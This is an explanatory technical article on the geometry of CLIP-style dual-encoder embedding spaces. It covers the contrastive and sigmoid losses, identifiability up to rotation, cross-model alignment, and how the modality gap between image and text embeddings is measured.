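# The linear geometry of dual-encoder image-text embedding spaces such as CLIP

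## How two separate encoders come to share one space

A dual-encoder image-text model consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained together on pictures and their captions. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Training moves the embedding of a picture towards the embedding of its own caption and away from the embeddings of other captions. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. SigLIP, a family of models from Google DeepMind, followed in 2023 with a different training loss. People use such models to find photographs from a typed description, to sort pictures into categories without collecting labelled examples, and to process images in larger systems.

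The two networks, called towers, produce embeddings of the same length, so a picture and a sentence become two points in one space, called the joint space. We can then measure how far apart they are, or test whether painting a car red moves its picture's embedding in the same direction as adding the word "red" moves its caption's embedding. The towers share no weights and exchange no information while they run, so the text tower produces the same embedding for "a red car" whichever picture it is paired with. Picture and text interact only at the end, through the dot product of their embeddings.

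### One photograph and one caption

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained eight versions of CLIP for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Suppose one of them, ViT-L/14, receives a photograph of a dog and the caption "a photo of a dog".

The image tower is a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted this design from language processing, and CLIP uses it with minor changes. The tower cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A learned matrix turns the 588 colour values of each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. At the front of the sequence, the tower puts one extra vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every image. It also adds a position marker to each vector.

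These 257 vectors then pass through 24 layers. In each layer, an attention step gives every vector a weighted mixture of information from the others, and a small network then processes each vector separately. Each step adds its output to the vector it received, so a vector at any depth equals its starting value plus everything the layers have added so far. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the tower keeps only the class token's vector, which by then contains information from the whole image, and rescales its entries to a standard mean and spread (layer normalisation).

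The text tower is also a transformer, with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. It lower-cases the caption, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adds a start token before them and an end-of-text token after them. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the end-of-text token can draw on the entire caption. The tower keeps that token's vector, again after layer normalisation.

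At this point the photograph is a vector of 1,024 numbers and the caption a vector of 768, and nothing makes the fifth number of one correspond to the fifth number of the other. A learned matrix at the end of each tower projects its vector into the joint space, which in ViT-L/14 has 768 dimensions. Radford and colleagues noticed no difference in training efficiency between this linear projection and the non-linear kind popular at the time, and used the linear one. Because the projection is linear, directions in the joint space correspond to directions inside the tower. If W is the projection matrix, h the tower's last vector and w any vector in the joint space, then w·(Wh) = (Wᵀw)·h, so measuring along w in the joint space is the same as measuring along Wᵀw inside the tower. The image projection also reduces 1,024 dimensions to 768, so it discards at least 256 dimensions of the image tower's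 last vector, and any information in them cannot affect comparisons with text.

Finally, each tower divides its projected vector by its own length. Both embeddings now have length 1 and lie on the surface of a sphere, and their inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them, a number from −1 to 1. Writing x for the image embedding, y for the text embedding and τ for a positive number called the temperature, the score of the pair is

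s = (x · y) / τ

The temperature, τ, is a single learned number for the whole model. Cosines span a narrow range, so the model divides them by τ, a small number, to spread them out. A softmax then turns the resulting scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07. Training adjusts the logarithm of the multiplier 1/τ, so Hugging Face's version of the model lists a starting value of 2.6592, the natural logarithm of 1/0.07. Training became unstable when the multiplier grew too large, so the researchers capped it at 100. According to the code repository for OpenAI's *CLIP*, the released model's scores are cosines times 100, which means a temperature of 0.01.

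A multiplier of 100 turns small differences in cosine into large differences in probability. The repository includes an example with one image and the captions "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", for which a smaller CLIP model gives probabilities of 99.3, 0.4 and 0.3 per cent. These probabilities imply that the cosine for "a diagram" was only about 0.055 higher than for "a dog" and 0.058 higher than for "a cat". At the starting temperature of 0.07, the same embeddings would have given "a diagram" about 53 per cent. A high probability from CLIP therefore shows that the image is closer to one caption than to the others, but is very weak evidence that it is close to that caption. In fact, image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the sphere, a separation known as the modality gap.

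### The contrastive loss

Radford and colleagues first trained an image network and a text transformer to write each picture's caption. This model learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words the caption contained. Replacing word prediction with CLIP's eventual task, matching each picture to its caption, made learning another four times as efficient. The team trained the final models on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768.

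For a batch of N pairs, the model computes the score of every image with every caption. Let sᵢⱼ be the score of image i with caption j, so that the matching pairs are those with i = j. The contrastive loss, also known as InfoNCE, is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first term is the logarithm of the probability of choosing the right caption for image i from all the captions in the batch, and the second is the logarithm of the probability of choosing the right image for caption i from all the images. Including both makes the loss symmetric between images and captions.

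A batch of two pairs is small enough to work by hand. Take a photograph of a dog and one of a car, each with its caption, invent cosines of 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and set the temperature to 0.1. The scores are then:

| | Caption "a dog" | Caption "a car" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the dog | 4 | 1 |
| Photograph of the car | 2 | 3 |

Along the rows, the dog photograph's own caption has a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹) = 0.953, and the negative logarithm of that gives a loss of 0.049. The car photograph's caption has a probability of e³/(e³ + e²) = 0.731, for a loss of 0.313. Down the columns, the correct photograph has a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e²) = 0.881 for the dog caption and e³/(e³ + e¹) = 0.881 for the car caption, for a loss of 0.127 each. The total loss is the average of these four losses, 0.154. Equal probabilities for the two options would give a loss of 0.693. About half of the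 total comes from the car photograph, whose own caption scores only one point higher than the wrong one, so training will correct that match most strongly.

This calculation depends only on the differences between scores within a row or column, so adding 5 to all four scores would change neither the probabilities nor the loss. The calculation also treats every off-diagonal pair as a mismatch, which is often wrong in a batch of 32,768. Such a batch may contain dozens of dogs, and the loss will push a photograph of one dog away from the caption of another even when the caption fits both. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) call this assumption "usually noisy and imperfect" in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, but their method also makes it.

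### SigLIP's loss

What Zhai and colleagues changed is the question that the loss puts to each pair. Under the contrastive loss the captions in a batch compete with one another for an image. SigLIP instead treats every combination of image and caption as a separate yes-or-no problem: do these two belong together? With t for the multiplier 1/τ, and z equal to 1 for a matching pair and −1 for a mismatched one, the loss is

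L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log( 1 + exp( −zᵢⱼ (t xᵢ·yⱼ + b) ) )

This loss adds a learned bias, b. A batch of N pairs has N matches and N² − N mismatches, and without a bias the first training steps would go toward correcting for this imbalance. Zhai and colleagues start t at 10 and b at −10. If the cosines are initially near zero, each possible image-text pairing has a match probability of about 1 in 22,000, not far from the true proportion of 1 in 32,768 in a batch of 32,768 pairs.

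The bias also sets an absolute threshold. Go back to the dog and the car and let b be −2.5. The two matching pairs, at 4 and 3, fall on the "yes" side and the mismatched ones, at 1 and 2, on the "no" side, for a loss of 0.676. Add 5 to every score, keeping b fixed, and all four pairs come out as matches. The loss rises steeply, although the ranking of the captions has not changed at all. (In training, b itself can shift to compensate.)

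In practice the two losses perform more alike than their formulas suggest. Zhai and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same data and found the sigmoid version clearly better at batch sizes below 16,000, with the gap closing as batches grew. The sigmoid loss also needs less memory, because no step requires a sum over the whole batch. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sigmoid loss and adds others during training, including losses for captioning and for predicting masked image patches. Each tower uses a learned attention step to pool all its output vectors into one, as it has no class token or end-of-text token to read from. Among the large models in the paper's comparison, ImageNet accuracy without labelled examples was 75.5 per cent for CLIP, 80.5 for SigLIP and 82.5 for SigLIP 2, though these models differ in data, patch size and image resolution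 as well as in loss.

### Classification as a linear readout

Those accuracies come from zero-shot classification, which needs no training images from the benchmark. To sort pictures into dogs, cats and cars, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "A photo of a dog.", embeds the captions once, and assigns each picture to the caption with the highest score. The procedure is the same for SigLIP. As *BiCLIP* (2026) notes, users typically put SigLIP's scores through a softmax over the categories, although the model wasn't trained with one, and the bias cancels because it is the same for every category.

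A linear classifier multiplies its input by one weight vector per category and picks the category with the largest result. Zero-shot classification does the same, with the image embedding x as the input and the caption embedding yₖ divided by the temperature as the weight vector for category k. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as generating the weights of a linear classifier with unit-length weights and no bias term. They also averaged the embeddings of 80 phrasings for each ImageNet category, which raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over the single default phrasing. The classifier stayed linear because the average of several weight vectors is another weight vector.

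The choice between any two categories depends on a single vector. The picture is classified as a dog rather than a cat when x·(y_dog − y_cat) is positive. A concept direction is a direction along which embeddings vary when a single concept changes, such as the colour of a car. A linear readout is a weight vector whose inner product with an embedding predicts whether a concept is present. A concept's direction and its readout can point different ways. Suppose that in two dimensions redness moves embeddings along (1, 0) and brightness moves them along (1, 1). The readout (1, −1) detects redness and is unaffected by brightness, but it points 45 degrees away from the redness direction.

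A probe is a linear readout learned from labelled data, and it provides a standard for judging the readouts that captions supply. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP matched a probe trained on four labelled images per category, on average over 20 datasets. Probes trained on the full training sets did better than zero-shot CLIP, by 10 to 25 percentage points on most datasets. On ImageNet, the probe scored 85.4 per cent and zero-shot CLIP scored 76.2. So a linear readout can extract information from CLIP's image features that the caption vectors miss. But some of the probe's lead is specific to its training photographs. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings, the ImageNet probe scored 66.2 per cent and zero-shot CLIP scored 72.3.

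### The comparison with language models

Most geometric interpretability methods were developed for language models such as GPT. These are single-stream decoders, which pass one sequence of hidden states through their layers and use one output matrix, the unembedding, to turn the final hidden state into token scores. The unembedding has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the inner product of its vector with the final hidden state. CLIP scores a caption by the inner product of its embedding with the image embedding, so the text encoder resembles an unembedding matrix with a row for every possible caption.

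The resemblance covers only the last step. Before that step, the model has two residual streams, 1,024 and 768 numbers wide in ViT-L/14, which developed from different inputs and were connected only through the loss. Which single-stream interpretability methods still work on a model with two encoders, and under what conditions, depends on how much of the streams' geometry the loss determined. It also depends on whether the towers share concept directions, so that a vector for "red" found among captions also describes what happens to images when something turns red. The loss depends on the embeddings only through inner products between images and texts, and Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* that rotating all the embeddings of both towers together leaves those inner products unchanged.

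## What the training loss fixes about the geometry and what it leaves free

Because the loss depends only on image-text scores, two models that give each image-caption pair the same score have the same loss, even if their embeddings are very different. To work out what training determines, we need to find the scores that minimise the loss, and then all the sets of embeddings that produce those scores.

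### The best possible score

Take one picture x and the N captions of its batch, in random order. One caption is the picture's own, so it comes from p(y|x), the distribution of captions that people write for that picture. The others belong to other pictures and come from p(y), the distribution of captions in general. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption j is the right one is proportional to p(yⱼ|x) times the product of p(yᵢ) over all the other captions. Dividing by the product over all N captions leaves

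P(j is the match) = r(x, yⱼ) / Σₖ r(x, yₖ), where r(x, y) = p(y|x) / p(y)

The model's estimate of this probability is exp(s(x, yⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(s(x, yₖ)), and the loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true value. That requires s(x, y) = log r(x, y) + c(x). The term c(x) can be any number that depends only on the picture, because it cancels in the softmax. The other half of the loss, which chooses a picture for each caption, requires s(x, y) = log r(x, y) + d(y) by the same argument. Both conditions hold only if c(x) = d(y) for every pair, so both terms must equal a single constant C. Since r(x, y) is also p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)), the best score is

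s*(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ] + C

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the picture and the caption, which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Gupta and colleagues give the full derivation and note that their result also covers SigLIP's loss. For SigLIP, the best score, including the bias, is the PMI minus log(N − 1), a constant set by the ratio of mismatches to matches.

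PMI can rank captions differently from their probability given the image. Suppose people caption a photograph of a basenji "a dog" 20 per cent of the time and "a basenji" 2 per cent of the time, and these phrases make up 1 per cent and 0.001 per cent of all captions. The ratios are 20 and 2,000, so the PMIs are 3.0 and 7.6. The best score is much higher for "a basenji", although people choose that caption a tenth as often.

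No real model reaches this optimum. The PMI of a pair that never occurs together is minus infinity, while CLIP's scores, at a temperature of 0.01, cannot go below −100. The number of dimensions also restricts the scores. A table of scores for many pictures and captions is the product of a matrix of image embeddings and a matrix of text embeddings, so its rank is at most 768 for ViT-L/14 (or 769 with a bias). A table of true PMIs can have a far higher rank. For example, if each of 1,000 pictures has one high PMI with its own caption and the same low PMI with the other 999, the table has a rank of at least 999, and no set of 768-dimensional embeddings reproduces it exactly. A model could still match every picture to its caption, because matching only requires each picture's own caption to score highest.

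### Changes that leave every score the same

Now suppose that a model's scores are settled. Choose any invertible matrix A, multiply every image embedding by A, and multiply every text embedding by A⁻ᵀ, the transpose of A's inverse. All the inner products between images and texts stay the same:

(Ax) · (A⁻ᵀy) = xᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀy = x · y

Suppose, in two dimensions, that we apply A to every image embedding and A⁻ᵀ to every caption embedding, where A doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and A⁻ᵀ does the reverse. An image at (0.6, 0.8) moves to (1.2, 0.4), and a caption at (0.8, 0.6) moves to (0.4, 1.2). Their inner product is 0.96 before and after. A second image at (0.8, −0.6), perpendicular to the first, moves to (1.6, −0.3). The cosine between the two images rises from 0 to 0.87, although neither image's inner product with any caption has changed.

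Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that a linear change of this kind is the only freedom left in a large family of models. The family consists of models that turn inner products f(x)·g(y) into probabilities with a softmax. Suppose that two such models, one with f and g and the other with f′ and g′, assign the same probabilities to everything. Compare the probabilities of two captions, a and b, for one picture. In the ratio, the softmax denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives

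(g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x)

In d dimensions, d pairs of captions give d linear equations. If the difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, the equations have one solution, f′(x) = Af(x), with the same matrix A for every picture. Roeder and colleagues call this independence requirement the diversity condition. Meeting it takes at least d + 1 captions, or 769 for ViT-L/14, which is few compared with the hundreds of millions the model trained on. A similar argument gives a linear map for the captions. This property, that training determines the embeddings up to a linear map, is called linear identifiability.

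GPT-2 and GPT-3 belong to the same family. For them, x is the preceding text, f(x) is the final hidden state, and g(y) is the unembedding vector of the next token y. The cosine between two hidden states therefore depends on a matrix A that the loss does not determine, so researchers have to choose an inner product, such as the causal inner product, to measure angles.

Dual encoders are better off here because they normalise their embeddings. The example above gave the two pictures lengths of 1.26 and 1.63, but CLIP and SigLIP only produce vectors of length 1. If A must keep every image embedding at length 1, then

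xᵀ(AᵀA − I)x = 0

for every image embedding x. The matrix AᵀA − I is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, or 295,296 for 768 dimensions. Each picture contributes one linear equation in those entries. When the pictures vary enough to supply that many independent equations, the only solution is AᵀA = I, which means that A is a rotation, possibly combined with a mirror reflection. For such a matrix A⁻ᵀ equals A, so the captions must rotate together with the pictures. Gupta and colleagues prove this result and also treat the case in which the image embeddings do not fill the whole space. The scores then determine only the part of a caption's embedding that lies in the span of the images. Whatever lies outside that span contributes nothing to any score.

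### One rotation for two separately trained models

These results concern models with identical scores, but two models trained on different data might have different target scores. Gupta and colleagues show that the targets still agree, up to a constant, if both datasets are filtered versions of one underlying distribution of pictures and captions. Each filter may keep some pictures and some captions more often than others, but it must select the two independently, so that a caption's chance of being kept does not depend on its picture. This is a strong assumption, and a filter for English text violates it if photographs of baseball have English captions more often than photographs of sumo do.

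Whether real models come close is something to measure, and the team did so with three pairs:

- OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 and a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, an open dataset
- OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and SigLIP
- OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and FLAVA, an image-text model from Meta

The first pair is less independent than it looks, because LAION-400M was filtered with CLIP to remove captions that matched their images poorly. This filtering also depends on the image and caption jointly, which the theory does not allow.

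The test images came from five datasets: Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 cat and dog breeds), CIFAR-100, Caltech-101, STL10 and DTD (textures). For each pair of models, the team embedded the same images with both image towers and subtracted each model's mean embedding. They then computed the orthogonal matrix Q that brings the first model's embeddings closest to the second's. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If the columns of X and X̃ are the centred embeddings from the first and second models, and X̃Xᵀ has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ when the models have the same number of dimensions.

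On Oxford Pets, applying Q to the first model's image embeddings raised their average cosine with the second model's embeddings of the same images from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. Q was fitted without captions, yet it also raised the cosine between matching text embeddings from near zero to between 0.6 and 0.8, according to the project page of Gupta and colleagues. Images from about 10 to 15 of the 37 breeds were enough to find a good Q, and a Q fitted on Oxford Pets also worked on Caltech-101 once the team had recomputed the means.

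The cosines somewhat overstate the fit because of how the mapping handles means. It subtracts the first model's mean, applies Q, and adds the second model's mean, using separate means for images and texts. All the Oxford Pets captions have the form "a photo of a {breed}, a type of pet", so their embeddings probably lie close together. If so, a useless map that sent every caption to the second model's mean caption embedding would also produce a high cosine. Computing the text means also requires embedding some captions with both models, so only the rotation Q comes from images alone.

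Retrieval is a better test, since a map that sent every caption to one point would fail it. When the team looked up each mapped caption's nearest neighbour among the second model's captions, the share of neighbours with the right breed rose from near chance to near perfect. The mapped images also remained easy to classify with the second model's captions. Accuracy with both images and captions mapped from the first model is less informative, because rotating both leaves the first model's scores unchanged, whatever the second model is like. Mean-centring raised the pointwise cosines considerably but made little difference to these class-level results. In the exact theory it is unnecessary, because a rotation that maps every embedding correctly also maps the mean correctly. The need for it in practice shows that the models differ by a constant offset as well as a rotation.

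The team also tried more flexible maps, an unconstrained linear map and a small neural network. Both fitted the images more closely, but classification with mapped captions got worse. The algebra predicts this for the linear map: if A relates the images of two models, then A⁻ᵀ relates their texts, and applying A itself to the captions is correct only when A is a rotation. (The paper's main text and appendix disagree about whether the flexible maps raised or lowered the cosine between captions, but both report the loss in classification.)

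Fitting the rotation on captions and applying it to images recovered much of the classification accuracy, but it left the two models' image embeddings further apart than fitting it on images did. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the sparse information in class captions. For Oxford Pets, with one template and 37 breeds, the fit uses 37 captions, which after centring span at most 36 of the 512 or 768 dimensions, so they don't determine the rotation in the remaining dimensions.

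Even the image fits do not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires 295,296 independent equations in 768 dimensions, but the Oxford Pets training set has only 2,944 images, and the method constrains Q to be orthogonal instead of inferring this from the data. The evidence for a shared rotation is that it also works on captions and on a second dataset, neither of which was used in the fit. Two OpenAI models that probably trained on the same data, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, aligned better than models with different training data, as the theory would suggest.

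### Similarity between two images or two captions

People often use one tower alone, for instance to find photographs that resemble a given photograph. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati et al., 2025) argues that this is a poor use of CLIP because the loss never compares two images or two texts. Its example is a picture with two captions that fit it equally well, each at an angle θ to the picture. The angle between the captions can then be anything from 0 to 2θ. If each caption has a cosine of 0.3 with the picture, the two captions could coincide or could have a cosine as low as −0.82.

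Other pictures narrow this range. If two captions have the same score with every picture in a set that spans the joint space, they must be the same vector. This agrees with the identifiability results, since a rotation preserves all the angles within each tower. So the loss constrains similarities between images and between texts, but only indirectly, and the constraint can be loose. Suppose that no caption has a component larger than 0.001 along some direction. If two pictures lie 0.5 apart along that direction, this changes their cosines with any caption by at most 0.0005, which is 0.05 in score after multiplication by 100. The difference between the pictures then has little effect on the loss, even though it is large in a direct comparison of the two.

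Gupta and colleagues derive a bound that shows the same weakness. If two models' image-text cosines differ by at most ε, a linear map can bring their image embeddings to within √d·ε/σ of each other, where d is the embedding dimension and σ is the smallest singular value of a matrix of d reference caption embeddings. If the caption embeddings have unit length, σ is at most 1. With 768 dimensions and ε = 0.01, the bound is therefore at least 0.28, for image embeddings of length 1. The actual differences may be much smaller, but nearly equal image-text cosines don't guarantee that two models agree closely on which images are alike.

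To test whether the looseness matters in practice, Mistretta and colleagues turned comparisons within one modality into comparisons between modalities. For image-to-image search, they put an invented word, represented by a trainable vector, after "a photo of" and ran the phrase through the frozen text tower. They adjusted the vector step by step to raise the cosine between the text embedding and the query image's embedding. They then compared the resulting text embedding with the embeddings of other images, so the search used the image-text similarity that CLIP was trained on. With a single invented word, the cosine never came close to 1, which kept the text embedding from simply reproducing the image embedding. For text-to-text search they did the reverse, optimising artificial image patches until the image tower's output resembled the caption's embedding.

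Across more than fifteen datasets, these roundabout searches performed better than direct comparisons within one tower, even though the conversion is imperfect and probably loses information. Using the same conversion to turn zero-shot classification into a comparison within one modality lowered accuracy, which suggests that the gain in search does not come simply from the optimisation cleaning up the embeddings, for example by removing details that words cannot express. The advantage of the roundabout search also shrank in a CLIP model fine-tuned to narrow the modality gap, and the problem with direct comparisons was much smaller in SLIP, whose training adds a loss on pairs of images. The problem therefore seems to come from what the standard loss omits, though the experiments show only that similarity within a tower is worse than it could be.

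Gupta and colleagues report that several CLIP models have closely matching image-text similarities but not image-image similarities. This is weaker evidence for the same conclusion than it seems, because the image-image quantity in their formula is the inner product of one picture's embedding in the first model with another picture's embedding in the second. Rotating either model's embeddings changes that number, so it could be arbitrary even for two models with identical similarities between images. Their alignment experiment is more informative. A rotation preserves all the angles among the centred image embeddings, so if one rotation brings two models' image embeddings close together, those angles must be broadly similar in both models. The match is only approximate, since a cosine of 0.8 to 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 to 37 degrees.

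### Angles, axes and distances

The training loss gives no meaning to individual coordinates of the joint space. Replacing the final projection matrix W of each tower with QW, where Q is any rotation shared by both towers, changes the coordinates of the embeddings but leaves every score the same. A finding that coordinate 133 responds to dogs therefore concerns one trained network. It may be true of that network, since common optimisers adjust weights coordinate by coordinate and can favour particular axes, but there is no reason to expect coordinate 133 to respond to dogs in another network.

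A different loss can fix the axes. In *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023) replace the inner product Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ with a weighted sum Σᵢ sᵢxᵢyᵢ, with a learned non-negative weight sᵢ for each coordinate, and penalise correlations between coordinates. A rotation then changes the loss because it mixes coordinates with different weights. For a mathematically simpler contrastive loss, Zhang and colleagues prove that the best embeddings are unique except for the sign of each coordinate, provided that certain singular values of the data are all different. They extend the method to CLIP, but the standard CLIP and SigLIP models lack such weights.

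Independent component analysis (ICA) can instead use the data to choose axes for a trained model. It rescales the embeddings to have equal variance in all directions, then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) shows that under suitable conditions this leaves only the order and signs of the axes undetermined. The paper also distinguishes statistical identifiability, which means recovering the same axes in every training run, from structural identifiability, which means recovering the factors that actually produced the data. Structural identifiability needs further assumptions about the data, so an axis that appears in every CLIP model could still be a mixture of, say, colour and lighting.

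The training loss leaves the rotation of the embedding space free, but rotation does not change angles. The angle between an image and a caption is the best-supported quantity in the space because the loss acts on it directly, although the contrastive loss depends only on differences between scores. Angles between two images, or between two concept directions in the same tower, can also be measured and compared across models, but they deserve less confidence because the loss controls them only through the other modality, and weakly where that modality varies little. The same is true of distances within a tower, since the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them. If two photographs are close together in CLIP's space, similar captions will fit them, but two photographs that are far apart may differ mainly in ways that captions seldom mention.

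## The modality gap: how it is measured and what shape it has

In CLIP's joint space, an everyday photograph and its own caption have a cosine similarity of about 0.30, while two unrelated photographs have one of about 0.47. Liang, Zhang and colleagues named this separation of images from captions the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022). Researchers now use the name for three quantities: the distance between the average image and the average caption, how easily a flat boundary divides images from captions, and the distance between a picture and its own caption.

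### Three quantities under one name

Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs that people have captioned by hand. The gap vector is the mean image embedding m minus the mean caption embedding c:

Δ = m − c = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ − (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ

For CLIP, its length was 0.82. Squaring the length shows what it measures:

‖Δ‖² = m·m + c·c − 2 m·c

All embeddings have length 1, so m·m is the average cosine between two images, c·c is the average cosine between two captions, and m·c is the average cosine between an image and a randomly chosen caption. (The few pairs of an item with itself make no difference at this sample size.) The means are therefore far apart when embeddings are more similar within a modality than across modalities. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.47 for CLIP's images and 0.51 for its captions. With a gap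 of 0.82, these figures imply an average cosine of about 0.15 between images and random captions.

Linear separability is a different property from the distance between the centres. Two thin parallel sheets of points are separable however close they are, while two broad clouds can overlap even if their centres are far apart. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) trained a linear classifier to tell CLIP embeddings of COCO images from those of COCO captions, and it made no errors using only two of the 512 coordinates.

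*Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) proves that some separation is unavoidable in an idealised case. The theorem assumes that every matching pair has a positive cosine, every mismatched pair has a negative one, and there are at least d + 2 pairs in d dimensions. Some plane through the origin then has every image on one side and all but at most d captions on the other. With ten billion pairs and a thousand dimensions, at most one caption in ten million is an exception. CLIP's images and captions also separate, even though CLIP does not meet the theorem's assumptions, because even random image-caption pairs have a positive cosine on average.

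The distance within a matching pair is larger than the distance between the means. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, measured an average of 1.18 for CLIP on COCO, which corresponds to a cosine of 1 − 1.18²/2 = 0.30. The differences xᵢ − yᵢ average to Δ, so each one equals Δ plus a remainder specific to that pair, and the average squared distance splits in the same way:

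1.39 ≈ 0.67 (from Δ) + 0.72 (from the remainders)

The distance between the means therefore accounts for only about half of the squared distance between a picture and its caption. A method could reduce Δ to zero and still leave matching pairs well apart, so it makes sense to report both, as *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) does.

| Pair of embeddings, CLIP on COCO | Average cosine |
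|---|---|
| Two captions | 0.51 |
| Two photographs | 0.47 |
| A photograph and its own caption | about 0.30 |
| A photograph and a random caption | about 0.15 |

### Weaknesses of the distance between means

Most papers report the length of Δ because it takes one line of code and needs no matched pairs. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) lists four problems with this measure. It doesn't account for how much of the sphere a model uses, so the same distance can separate two compact clusters in one model and two widely spread clouds in another. It also doesn't depend on which image belongs to which caption, so the means could coincide even if every pair were badly matched, for example if the captions occupied the same region as the images but were rotated within it. A few coordinates with extreme values can dominate it. Finally, it measures a straight line through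 the inside of the sphere, although all the embeddings lie on the surface.

Their alternative, the relative modality gap, uses the distance (1 − cosine)/2, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the average distance within matching pairs divided by the sum of that distance and the average distance between items of the same modality. For the cosines in the table, these two distances are 0.35 and about 0.255, so the relative gap is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.255) = 0.58. A value of 0.5 would mean that, on average, a picture is as far from its caption as two random items of the same modality are from each other.

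The relative gap and the distance between means can rank models differently. Schrodi and colleagues evaluated CLIP models trained on CommonPool, a collection of web image-text pairs for testing data filters. On COCO, a model trained on the smallest pool without filtering had a relative gap of 0.533 and a distance between means of 0.733. A model trained on a filtered version of the largest pool had almost the same relative gap, 0.531, but a larger distance between means, 0.849.

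A weakness of the relative gap is that it measures how badly pairs match as well as how far apart the modalities are. If images and captions filled exactly the same region but were paired at random, it would be 0.5, even though the modalities would not be separated at all. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) points out that studies of the gap often measure different things, such as the distance between the means or separability, which also depends on how each cloud spreads. Two papers can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a method "closes the gap" even when their measurements are consistent.

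### Narrow cones, even without training

Image and text embeddings can form separate clouds only if neither cloud fills the whole sphere, so Liang and colleagues first looked at one encoder at a time. For each encoder, they computed the cosine between every pair of 5,000 embeddings. The average was 0.47 for CLIP's image transformer, 0.51 for its text transformer, and 0.56 for a ResNet-18, an older kind of image network, trained on ImageNet. The lowest cosines were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.23, so every pair was less than 90 degrees apart. Random directions in 512 dimensions would have cosines close to zero, about half of them negative. The researchers call this concentration of embeddings the cone effect.

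These cones are narrow only in the sense that they cover a tiny fraction of the sphere. An average cosine of 0.47 between images places a typical image about 47 degrees from the direction of the mean image, which is not a small angle. But in hundreds of dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to 90 degrees from any given direction, so very little of it lies within 47 degrees.

The cones exist before training. In a ResNet with random weights, the average cosine between two embeddings was 0.99. The effect also appeared when the inputs were random noise, so the content of the photographs and the frequency of words cannot explain it alone. It depended on the non-linear steps in the network. Stacks of random linear layers showed little of it, while two random layers with a sigmoid function gave an average cosine of 0.99.

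Liang and colleagues also initialised one architecture 25 times with different random weights and gave each copy the same data. Each copy placed its embeddings in a different cone. A dual encoder has two towers with separate random weights, so its image and caption embeddings start out apart. In an untrained CLIP, the distance between the mean image and caption embeddings was 1.19. Researchers disagree about whether this starting position explains the gap after training.

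### Measurements on newer models

The 2022 study found the same separation in models that match text with video, medical images with text, and amino-acid sequences with text. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) examined six image-text models, from OpenAI's CLIP to SigLIP 2, and showed that the two modalities form distinct groups in linear projections of the embeddings. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) found a gap in every pretrained CLIP variant it tested, using 5,000 images with up to five captions each. It measured the gap in several ways, including the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between an image and a caption, minus the average distance between two images, minus the average distance between two captions. With squared distances, this formula would give 2‖Δ‖². With ordinary distances,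 it reaches zero only if the two clouds have the same distribution, so it also detects differences in shape. The paper concludes that the gap cannot be explained solely by how well a model retrieves matching pairs.

How the gap changes with scale is less clear. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) compared models of many sizes trained on CC12M, a set of about 12 million image-text pairs. The distance between the means mostly fell as either encoder grew, but it rose slightly for the largest text encoders when the image encoder was also large. In the CommonPool models of Schrodi and colleagues, the distance rose with scale. Without filtering, it was 0.733 for the smallest pool, of 12.8 million pairs, and 0.875 for the largest, of 12.8 billion.

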